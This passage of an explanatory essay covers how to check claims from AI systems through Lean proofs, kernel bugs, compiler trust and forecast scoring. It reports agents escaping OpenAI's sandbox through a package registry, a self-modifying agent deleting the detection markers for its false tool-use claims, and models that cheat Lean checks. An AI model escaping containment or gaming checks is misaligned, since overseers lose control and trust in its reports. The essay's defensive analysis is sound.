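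A better proposer still finds more proofs and more flaws within a given limit. The theorem also gives no error rate for the programs people write, and infinitely many mistakes could still be a tiny fraction of the cases. Somebody may still be able to prove a particular program safe. So for a gate, "our best AI looked for a flaw and found none" remains a report of a search, not a proof of safety, even as the AI improves. The listener should judge that report by how thorough the search was and how well it matched what an attacker would do.

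### Formal statements and their intended meaning

A misformalization is a formal statement that means something different from what its readers think. Suppose a persuader offers a machine-checked proof that a certain company can never make a loss. The formal statement defines profit as revenue minus costs, using the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The theorem is therefore true of every company, including those that lose money. The kernel would accept the proof, its list of axioms would look normal, and a summary in English would sound right.

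People also make such mistakes honestly. Miller's project concerned the Vlasov equation, which describes the average behavior of many particles. Under the definition Miller needed, something is a solution if it passes a test with every smooth function that is zero outside a bounded region. The code used a symbol that had once meant "infinitely differentiable" in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but had since come to mean "analytic", a stricter kind of smoothness. The only analytic function that is zero outside a bounded region is the zero function, and everything passes the test with that function. Lean accepted a theorem saying that certain particle systems solve the equation, but under this definition anything would have counted as a solution. A human reader caught the error with a query that took thirty seconds, and fixing it meant changing the definition in twelve places.

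Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, reports a milder error with the same symbol. The theorem assumed more than Ilin intended, so it covered fewer cases. Neither he nor the AI system noticed in ten days of work. Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Mathlib, spotted it soon after the announcement, in the only line he had checked.

These errors don't appear on the list of axioms, because they change the statement without changing the logic. AI systems that search for anything the kernel will accept are likely to run into them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of research agents that completed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition.

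The most systematic evidence comes from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, June 2026), an audit of five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Counting copies and later versions, the audit covered 13 collections with 10,318 problems. Its software reported risky patterns, such as a division with nothing to rule out zero, unless it could prove them harmless. It also checked for counterexamples and for assumptions that nothing could satisfy.

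The software reported 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, some of them false alarms, and the same fault can appear in several copies. For 398 findings, the software had mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. One collection of 325 problems, ProverBench, accounted for 208 of these, mainly because its files used unproved axioms. The audit also describes faults that take human judgment to find:

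| Type of defect | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part | The problem asks when two sides are equal, but the formal version covers only the inequality | Easier than intended |
| Contradictory assumptions | A condition that something be the smallest of its kind, written so that nothing can meet it | Any conclusion follows |
| Wrong numbers | "Positive integers" that include 0 | The statement may become false |
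| Lean's arithmetic | Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0 | The meaning changes unnoticed |
| Error in the source | The original problem swaps two variables | The formal version is faithful to a false claim |

Some of these defects reduce a gate's coverage and others reduce its soundness. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The faulty translations had prevented proofs of claims that were true as intended. If the formal statement is weaker than the claim, however, a proof can pass even though the claim is false. According to the audit, an AI system solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. A persuader would have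 a strong incentive to search for such differences and not disclose them.

Programs can catch some of these errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. The check was prompted by a theorem whose assumptions were contradictory, even though its translation back into ordinary language had looked faithful. The check wouldn't have caught the error in Miller's project, where the assumptions were consistent and the conclusion was empty.

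Language models can help find errors too, but they raise many false alarms. In the June audit, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors in a set of 92 problems, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. Newer models may well do better, although a persuader can target them too.

The listener is best protected if someone she trusts writes the formal statement before the persuader starts looking for a proof. If the persuader supplies the statement, someone has to read it and every definition it relies on. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. The listener can also ask for a second formal proof, showing that at least one realistic case satisfies all the assumptions. Ilin added such a proof at Gouëzel's suggestion.

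### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Many came with Lean proofs, but Kang and Kim don't say how many. They report that, according to OpenAI's notes, not all of the results had been formalized and some of the unformalized ones could have issues. All ten results in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), had Lean proofs.

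OpenAI soon withdrew three of the October manuscripts. Nagashima (2026) reports in *ProofStudio* that a sign error invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it. By October 9, OpenAI's count was down to 719.

The kernel would reject a formal proof that contained a sign error, but a written proof can contain the error even when its formal version passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The claim that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1 is true, because the expression equals *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used *(x − 1)(x + 1)²* instead, which is −1 when *x* is 0, and asked the model to write that argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who took the Lean file as a check of the written argument would have concluded that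 the false argument was sound.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order using another function's derivatives up to four orders higher. The closest result in the Lean code needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that the code doesn't certify the steps in the paper, so another mathematician who borrows the four-derivative lemma is relying on a result the kernel hasn't checked.

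They also prove that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical prose into formal language is, in general, harder than any problem in a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. Like Kang and Kim's theorem, this result is about handling every possible case, but careful people can often agree on what a particular sentence means.

Readers can also overestimate the main theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that OpenAI's result concerns fluids driven by an outside force, while most people who speak of the Navier-Stokes problem mean the versions without one. A listener who hears that AI has solved "the Navier-Stokes problem" may wrongly believe that the formal proof covers those versions.

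One of the best-known October results is the claim that the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. It has a Lean formalization, but OpenAI's own catalog lists the review status of its formalizations as "unchecked". Lean's kernel can certify that the formal statement has a proof, but people still have to confirm that the statement expresses what number theorists mean.

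The model failed on most of its 4,000 problems, but that doesn't make its Lean proofs any less valid. Results without Lean proofs call for more caution, because with so many attempts, some wrong arguments will probably look right. A listener who accepts only machine-checked proofs would not accept these results until someone formalized them.

### Proofs about the physical world

Suppose an engineer proves that a bridge can carry forty tonnes. The proof applies to beams of stated sizes and steel of a stated strength. If the real steel has rusted, the theorem is still true, but the bridge may collapse.

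Kang and Kim apply the same reasoning to computer systems. A proof that a system is safe guarantees safety only if the verifier is sound, the axioms don't contradict one another, the formal definition of safety matches what people mean by it, and the model covers everything the real system can do. Lean's kernel was not always sound in 2026. The consistency of the axioms is less worrying. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, but every proof in the same system shares this one assumption, and mathematicians have studied such assumptions for about a century.

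OpenAI's sandbox is an example of the last condition. The tests treated one component, a package registry, as a channel for downloading software. The real registry could also send requests to other servers, and the agents escaped through it. Kang and Kim argue that if somebody had proved the sandbox safe using the same model of the registry, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

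Advocates of provably safe systems still have a strong case, because a proof covers every input in the model, including those only a much cleverer attacker would find. The defender therefore doesn't have to outthink the attacker within the model. A proof also replaces a vague worry about a whole system with a short list of assumptions that people can examine separately. Kang and Kim recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that a safety proof exists before anyone deploys them. A 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", by David Dalrymple and colleagues, would require a model of the world, a formal definition of safety, and a verifier to check that the AI system meets the definition within the model.

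Such proofs are also becoming easier to produce. Nagashima describes work in which Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source software libraries would not crash. Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs. They hold under stated assumptions about how the programs run and how large the inputs are. Anthropic says the guarantee is also limited by how correct behavior is defined and how the machine is modeled.

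Skeptics doubt that this approach will extend much further. Yu and Jia point out that even the best-known verified programs, the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, depend on firmware and physical hardware that nobody has fully checked. A crash is also easy to define, but nobody has a formal definition of harming people that covers the cases they care about. Modeling a city or a human body accurately is far harder than modeling a software library. An attacker who can't break the proof will look for something the model leaves out, which the proof doesn't cover.

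The skeptics seem right about ambitious claims such as "this AI system will never harm anyone". The advocates have the better case where engineers can build the system to fit the model, as they can with much software and some hardware. In either case, a listener who accepts such a proof should record only that it establishes that the system behaves safely in the model. The claim that the real system behaves like the model needs separate evidence, such as measurements that other people can repeat. The premises of a machine-checked argument in ethics would likewise need support from outside the proof.

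## How proof checkers fail and who checks them

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. A bug in the kernel can let through a false claim with a certificate that looks valid. In 2026, people working with AI systems found a series of such bugs, first in the proof assistant Rocq and then in Lean.

### Why one false proof is enough

Someone looking for a fault usually tries to prove False, a statement that should have no proof. A kernel that accepts a proof of False will accept a proof of anything. To see why, suppose a statement A is both true and false. Since A is true, "A or the moon is made of cheese" is also true. But A is false, so the moon must be made of cheese. The same argument proves any other claim.

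A kernel fault is worse than an ordinary error rate suggests. A tax inspector who misses one false return in a thousand still catches the other 999, but a persuader who can use the fault to prove False can certify any claim. He only has to hide the trick inside a long proof of something plausible, since openly proving False would alarm readers.

### The faults found in 2026

In March, Tristan Stérin and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and three in unofficial checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. This was encouraging for Lean's users, but one failed search does not show that the kernel is sound.

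In July, Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's official kernel with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain small programs that run while Lean reads it, and such a program could use the fault to make the kernel accept any statement. According to the release notes for the repair (Lean, 2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel already had cruder ways to do this.

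Three days after that repair, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. People have tried to settle the question for nearly a century. Kumar had made his file with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. So did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

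The proof was invalid and passed the check only because of another kernel bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean team's account of what followed. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

On August 10, Lean 4.33.0 fixed three more faults that could have let false proofs through, and a fourth that possibly could have. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported another three, which he had found with the company's internal models. The developers fixed these in Lean 4.33.1 on August 21, and the next full release, in September, included the same fixes.

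| Repaired | Kind of fault | Repair | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | The kernel accepted some values containing undefined variables | It rejects them | Not reported |
| July 28 | The kernel left part of some data types unchecked | It checks that part | Did not have this fault, but an old version had another |
| August 21 | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Each comparison stands alone | Caught the false proofs |
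| August 21 | The kernel gave a wrong answer when it couldn't tell whether something was a proposition | It rejects such cases | Accepted the false proof |
| August 21 | A counter in the software that runs the kernel could overflow and corrupt memory | The counter stays at its limit | Unaffected |

According to the September notes for Lean 4.34.0, each of Selsam's faults needs a deliberately constructed input. A mathematician who checks only her own work is therefore very unlikely to run into one. The faults still matter to someone who relies on the checker as a gate, because it has to work against people who construct such inputs.

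### Keeping the kernel small

The oldest defense is to minimize the part of the system that everyone must trust. *50 years of proof assistants*, a history by Paulson, describes how Edinburgh LCF did this in the 1970s. Its programming language let only the kernel, the small trusted part, create objects of the type "theorem". The rest of the system, however complicated, could get a theorem only by having the kernel apply a rule of inference. Slides from ITP School 2023, a course on proof assistants, contrast this with the approach of the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, in which the system writes out a whole proof for a simple, separate checker to examine.

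HOL Light, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, has a kernel of about 500 lines. Lean's is much longer, partly because it handles complicated data types directly, and the Collatz fault was in the code that does this. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case with *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. Isabelle and HOL Light build such data types from simpler pieces outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction may make a proof fail but can't create a false theorem.

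A smaller kernel leaves more work to the software around it and can make checking slower. It also doesn't guarantee soundness. Paulson says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knows a monstrous new one will turn up tomorrow.

### Checking untrusted proofs separately

Another defense is to keep the author's programs away from the kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post in which two formal-methods specialists named Max and Thomas announce a bet, explains that a Lean file can change what the word `theorem` does, or write to the reader's disk and tamper with her copy of Lean. Checking a persuader's file can therefore mean running the persuader's program on her own computer.

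A tool called comparator deals with this by running the submitted file in a sandbox and exporting the proof as plain data. It then compares the result with a statement the listener trusts. The exported file can't run anything, so the kernel receives only the proof.

Comparator would have blocked three of the five soundness faults that the Lean developers repaired between July 22 and August 10. The other two, including the Collatz fault, were in the proof data, so exporting the proof did not remove them. Separating the proof from its author's programs is worthwhile, but the listener still has to rely on whatever kernel reads the data.

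### Independent checkers and shared faults

A reader can have several kernels check the same proof. Slides from Lean list a reference kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself, and anyone can submit another to a public site. When two kernels give different verdicts on a proof, at least one has a fault that its developers might never have found alone.

How much a second checker adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each checker misses one false proof in 1,000, so that *m* = 0.001, and let *s* be the share of those misses that both have in common. Then:

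*chance that both miss a false proof ≈ s × m + ((1 − s) × m)²*

The first term covers the shared misses, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. A third checker with the same shared faults would replace the square with a cube.

| Share of faults in common | Missed by both of two checkers | Missed by all of three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
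| 1 percent | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If two checkers share a tenth of their faults, the pair is about 100 times worse than two independent checkers, and adding a third like them gains almost nothing. Finding a checker that works differently would be better.

The 2026 record gives a little evidence about how often real checkers share faults. Lean's notes report on nanoda separately for four of the faults, and nanoda had one of them. Four cases are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that shared faults are not rare. Lean4lean is believed not to have had the fault nanoda had, but it did have the Collatz fault, because its code for handling the relevant data types was ported from the official kernel.

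In the Collatz case, however, the official kernel failed to check one part of the proof, according to the postmortem. Nanoda checked that part, but an unrelated fault made it accept what Kumar's file had put there. Someone else had reported nanoda's fault, and its developers had repaired it a week before the report about Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to Lean, suggested that models had become good enough to find such faults.

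This shows a limit of the arithmetic above, which assumes that false proofs arrive at random. A persuader can build a single proof around a different fault in each checker, so the relevant probability is that he finds a usable fault in every one. If he has a 20 percent chance of finding one in any given checker this year, and the chances are independent, he has a 4 percent chance of getting a false proof past two checkers and a 0.8 percent chance of getting it past three. Adding checkers still helps substantially, though much less than the table's top row suggests. The listener also needs current versions, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz file.

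### Checkers with proofs of their own

A checker can also come with a proof that it works, meaning that whenever it accepts a certificate, the claim really does follow. This is easiest when the certificate leaves the checker very little to do. Suppose a program reports that no choice of true or false for *x* and *y* satisfies all four of these conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
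4. not *x* or not *y*

In a format called LRAT, the certificate has two steps. The first step shows that *x* must be true, because if *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* and condition 2 would forbid it. The second step derives a contradiction, because when *x* is true, condition 3 requires *y* and condition 4 forbids it. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search and can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

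Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents write verified checkers for LRAT and several other proof formats. For most formats, separate agents wrote two checkers in different languages and verified them with different tools. Both checkers for one format accepted all 15,662 proofs in a test. The work also exposed soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and in five solvers, the programs whose answers such proofs support. One solver misformalized its input, producing valid proofs that refuted a different problem from the one it had received.

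Philipp then planted defects to see what the system would miss. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the process around them let defects through in six places. An earlier test had found a gap in one checker. When two of its exits were swapped, it still passed verification but printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. The proof had covered the checking but not the line that reported the result. Philipp extended the proof to cover the decision about which result to report, though he still lists the code that prints the words among the things to trust.

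He also acknowledges that the paired checkers are not fully independent. The agents writing the second checker read the definitions behind the first, and one of the programs that read input files followed the other's design. A mistake in those definitions or that design could therefore affect both checkers.

Carneiro has proved that parts of lean4lean, a checker for Lean, are correct, and this work exposed a soundness bug. The proof does not yet cover the complicated data types involved in the Collatz fault, which lean4lean shared with the official checker.

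### The critics and de Moura's reply

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have doubted machine-checked proof since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply that argument to the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, 162 of which had Lean proofs. They think formal proof only hides the chain of trust, and that readers who used to trust mathematicians must now trust a kernel, a compiler, an operating system and an AI model.

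The last item doesn't belong on the list, since the kernel's verdict doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. If the postmortem is right, DeMillo and Lipton are also wrong to blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean, because the two checkers had unrelated faults. The proposition fault that Selsam reported in August would have been a much better example.

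DeMillo and Lipton are more convincing about scale, where they warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". Formal proofs build on shared libraries, so one false result in a widely used library could support any number of false results elsewhere, and perhaps nobody would notice if the proofs were too long to read.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, accepts that mathematicians are right to ask whether it has bugs. He answers in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people in the Lean community ran OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. He thinks the remaining distrust has more to do with the ethics of AI companies.

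This is a good reply about the Navier-Stokes proof, because a false proof would have to get past every one of those checkers. It is weaker for proofs in general, because a persuader could find out which checkers people use and prepare for them.

The question became more pressing in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too much for anyone to read. The organization that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in it. The article adds that several versions of the kernel exist and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. That is probably true of most bugs, but it was not true of the proposition fault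 in August.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a false proof will soon fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and its flaw stays hidden for at least 48 hours. He expects AI companies to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. Such training has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and a model can hide a small trick in an enormous amount of code.

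Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, also expects models to cheat but thinks experts will catch them. Tricks tend to break easily, and Lean gives its users many ways to inspect a proof. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Everyone who reviewed Kumar's file closely, including Claude, found the cheat.

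Thomas seems right about cases where experts already suspect something. A claim to have settled a famous problem will attract scrutiny, but most certificates that a persuader sends to an ordinary listener will not, because nobody on the Lean forum would spend a weekend checking a proof about, for example, her pension.

### Compilers, hardware and the people in charge

Even a perfect kernel needs other software to run. The counter fault in August was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for the kernel and for other Lean programs. The developers also began to require a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because errors in older versions could in rare cases make Lean accept false results. *Who watches the watchers* discusses lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. Testing it with many unusual inputs exposed a memory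 fault in the runtime it uses.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a different gap, which it found while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The compiled version of one of Lean's functions for cutting up text didn't match the function's logical definition. Anyone who let compiled code count as part of a proof could use the mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel wasn't at fault. The proof's list of axioms included an extra entry for the compiler, so a listener who accepts only the three standard axioms would have rejected it.

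Some problems in a compiler leave no trace in its source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this alteration, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognize its own source code and add both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. After compiling the altered compiler, the attacker can delete both alterations from the source. Every later version built with that compiler will still contain them, and nobody can find them by reading the source code of either program.

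The same trick would work on a proof checker. A compiler could make the kernel accept one particular false proof, and nobody would discover this by reading the kernel's source code or even by proving that code correct.

David A. Wheeler, a security researcher, later developed a test for this. It uses a second compiler, of different origin, to compile the first compiler's source code. The resulting compiler may differ internally from the first but should do the same job, so when both compile that source code, their outputs should match bit for bit. A mismatch suggests that somebody has tampered with one of the compilers. The test misses an alteration hidden in both, so it also depends on independence. Writing checkers in different programming languages helps for the same reason, although many C++ and Rust compilers share a large component, LLVM.

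Hardware can fail too. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Stray radiation can flip a bit in memory. A program can also flip bits by reading neighboring memory over and over, an attack called Rowhammer. Running the check again on a different kind of machine protects against most accidents. It also makes a deliberate attack harder, since the attacker would have to corrupt both machines in the same way.

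The people who maintain a checker are harder to duplicate. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that for several years after 2015, only de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich added code to Lean. Far more people contribute now, but few of them understand the kernel well enough to judge changes to it.

A persuader may find it easier to win over one of these people than to find a fault. Something like this happened to XZ Utils, a compression tool used throughout the Linux world. From 2021, someone calling himself Jia Tan sent its only active maintainer useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer, who had spoken about his mental health, to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released versions with a back door that could have given him access to a huge number of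 servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance after noticing that logging in to his computer took half a second too long.

No step in that campaign required an unusually persuasive argument. The maintainer had good reasons to trust a patient contributor, and those reasons were part of the attack. A listener who changes her mind only when given a certificate could still end up with a bad checker because someone persuaded its maintainer to change it.

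The XZ back door also complicates the advice to keep checkers up to date, because it reached mostly systems that installed new versions quickly. One precaution is to run an old version alongside the new one for a while. A genuine fix to a soundness bug normally makes a checker reject more proofs, so a proof that passes only in the new version deserves a closer look.

Maintainers could also apply a similar rule to themselves and require a proof that each change to the kernel is safe. Carneiro plans to use lean4lean to help justify future changes to Lean's kernel in this way. A contributor's persuasiveness would then matter less, though people would still decide what the proof has to show.

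### Can a checker vouch for itself?

A proof assistant can prove part of its own reliability, but not enough to end this chain. Lean can prove that a checking program follows Lean's rules, which would catch errors like the Collatz fault, where the program failed to apply the rules properly.

If Lean's rules are consistent, Lean can't prove that they are, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. A stronger system can prove the rules consistent. In 2006, John Harrison added a powerful axiom to HOL Light and used the extended system to prove that ordinary HOL Light is consistent. But anyone who doubted the original system has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger one.

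Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, extends this from consistency to every statement. For any statement P, the system can prove □P → P, meaning "if this system proves P, then P is true", only when it can already prove P.

The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If the system proves A, it also proves □A.
- (b) It proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- (c) It proves that if □A, then □□A.

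It also uses a method of Gödel's for constructing a sentence S that is equivalent to "if the system proves S, then P". Now suppose the system proves □P → P. It can then prove each of these lines:

```
1.  S ↔ (□S → P)        by the construction of S
2.  □S → □(□S → P)      from 1, by (a) and (b)
3.  □S → (□□S → □P)     from 2, by (b)
4.  □S → □□S            by (c)
5.  □S → □P             from 3 and 4
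6.  □S → P              from 5 and the assumption □P → P
7.  S                   from 1 and 6
8.  □S                  from 7, by (a)
9.  P                   from 6 and 8
```

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is False. A system that proves its own consistency proves □False → False, so by Löb's theorem it also proves False.

A persuader could exploit this by proposing an axiom that sounds like ordinary trust in proof: "If this system, including this axiom, proves that the product is safe, then the product is safe." By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system can then prove that the product is safe, whatever the product is. A similar axiom about the old system alone would not have this effect. The listener should therefore be very suspicious of any axiom asserting that the system containing it is reliable.

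### Machines that rewrite themselves

The same difficulty arises when a mind tries to replace its own verifier. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its surroundings and its goal. Its rule for rewriting itself is extremely strict. It must first prove that making the change now will achieve more of the goal than continuing to search for a better one.

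Nobody has built a full Gödel machine that does anything useful, and nobody knows how to prove that a typical improvement to a complicated program will help. Löb's theorem adds a theoretical obstacle. If the new version also acts on whatever it proves, the old version would ideally show that those proofs will be correct, but it can't do so in general when both use the same proof system. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that, in one formal model, a simple agent of this kind can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself. They also found that a naive workaround lets an agent put off an important task forever, because it can always prove that a later version will do it.

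The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the requirement for proof. It keeps a collection of programs that write code, has them modify their own code, and tests the new versions on programming problems. Over one run, the success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 20 to 50 percent, and no proof-based machine has come close to that.

However, the system could exploit the tests. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their programs from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false claims. A proof requirement would have blocked that change, but it would almost certainly have blocked the useful ones too. A listener who wants to improve her rules for accepting claims faces the same usual tradeoff between soundness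 and coverage.

### The price of a trusted verifier

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that an AI system that may answer a question or abstain cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if a group of people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. An accurate, trusted system therefore has no chance of solving some of those problems.

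The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that always gives some response, and this short program G:

```
if A answers that G halts:
    run forever
otherwise:
    stop
```

If A answered that G halts, G would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G halts. People who trust A can conclude from this argument that G halts, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan give a longer construction for systems that use randomness or may fail to respond.

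These people have arguably proved only that G halts if A is accurate, and A could prove that conditional statement too. They get further by assuming that A is accurate, which A can't do without running into the trouble that Löb described. The theorem therefore doesn't show that human minds have a special power. A person would be stuck in the same way if the program consulted them instead of A. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's older argument that Gödel's work shows people can do mathematics that no machine can.

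This theorem barely limits a gate in practice, because hardly anyone needs to know whether G halts. Its more useful lesson is that a listener can't use a verifier to settle whether that verifier is trustworthy. In Panigrahy and Sharan's setup, it makes no difference whether people trust A because of a proof, its past performance or both, and their trust may be mistaken. A listener has to judge her verifier on such outside evidence, including how quickly its developers find and repair faults.

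Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers, if those probabilities have to match actual frequencies, as a good weather forecaster's do.

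## Forecasting records: what they show and how they are gamed

No proof can establish that a ceasefire will hold until spring or that a drug will pass its trial. For claims like these, the certificate can be a record of settled forecasts, and the verifier is whoever settles the questions and scores the forecasts. The record supports a new claim only if the source is still forecasting as well and as honestly as before. A persuader can stop doing so and still keep a good record.

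### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

*Brier score = average of (p − x)²*

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

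Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is *q* but says *p*. The score she should expect is:

*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

Her forecast doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so she expects her best score when she says exactly what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, prove that the Brier score is proper for questions with any number of possible answers. Some natural-looking rules are not. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *x*, a forecaster who believed an event was 70 percent likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70 percent and only 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

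A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs only if they want a good average score. A contest that rewards only the winner can encourage exaggeration, because bold forecasters are more likely to finish first as well as last. A persuader may also accept a slightly worse score to change someone's belief.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. One measures it by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing that probability with how often the events happened. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), quotes examples of poor calibration from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between 1985 and 2005, optimistic pundits gave 65 percent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that came true 12 percent of the time.

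The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

*Brier score = average of (f − p)² + average of f(1 − f)*

Here *f* is how often the event happened among forecasts that stated the same *p*. The first average measures miscalibration. The second, which statisticians call refinement, is small when the forecaster separates cases where the event almost always happens from cases where it almost never does.

Foster and Vohra illustrate the difference between calibration and usefulness with a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 0, 100, 0, 100 and is always right. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0. A third forecaster, who says 10, 90, 10, 90, is not calibrated, but he scores 0.01 and is far more useful than the one who always says 50.

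### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose a forecaster picks the right answer to 60 percent of yes-or-no questions. To tell her from someone who flips a coin, a listener needs about 150 independent questions. This assumes that the listener is willing to let one coin-flipper in 20 pass and wants an 80 percent chance of recognizing real skill. For a true accuracy *a*, the usual approximation is:

*n ≈ [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a))) ÷ (a − 0.5)]²*

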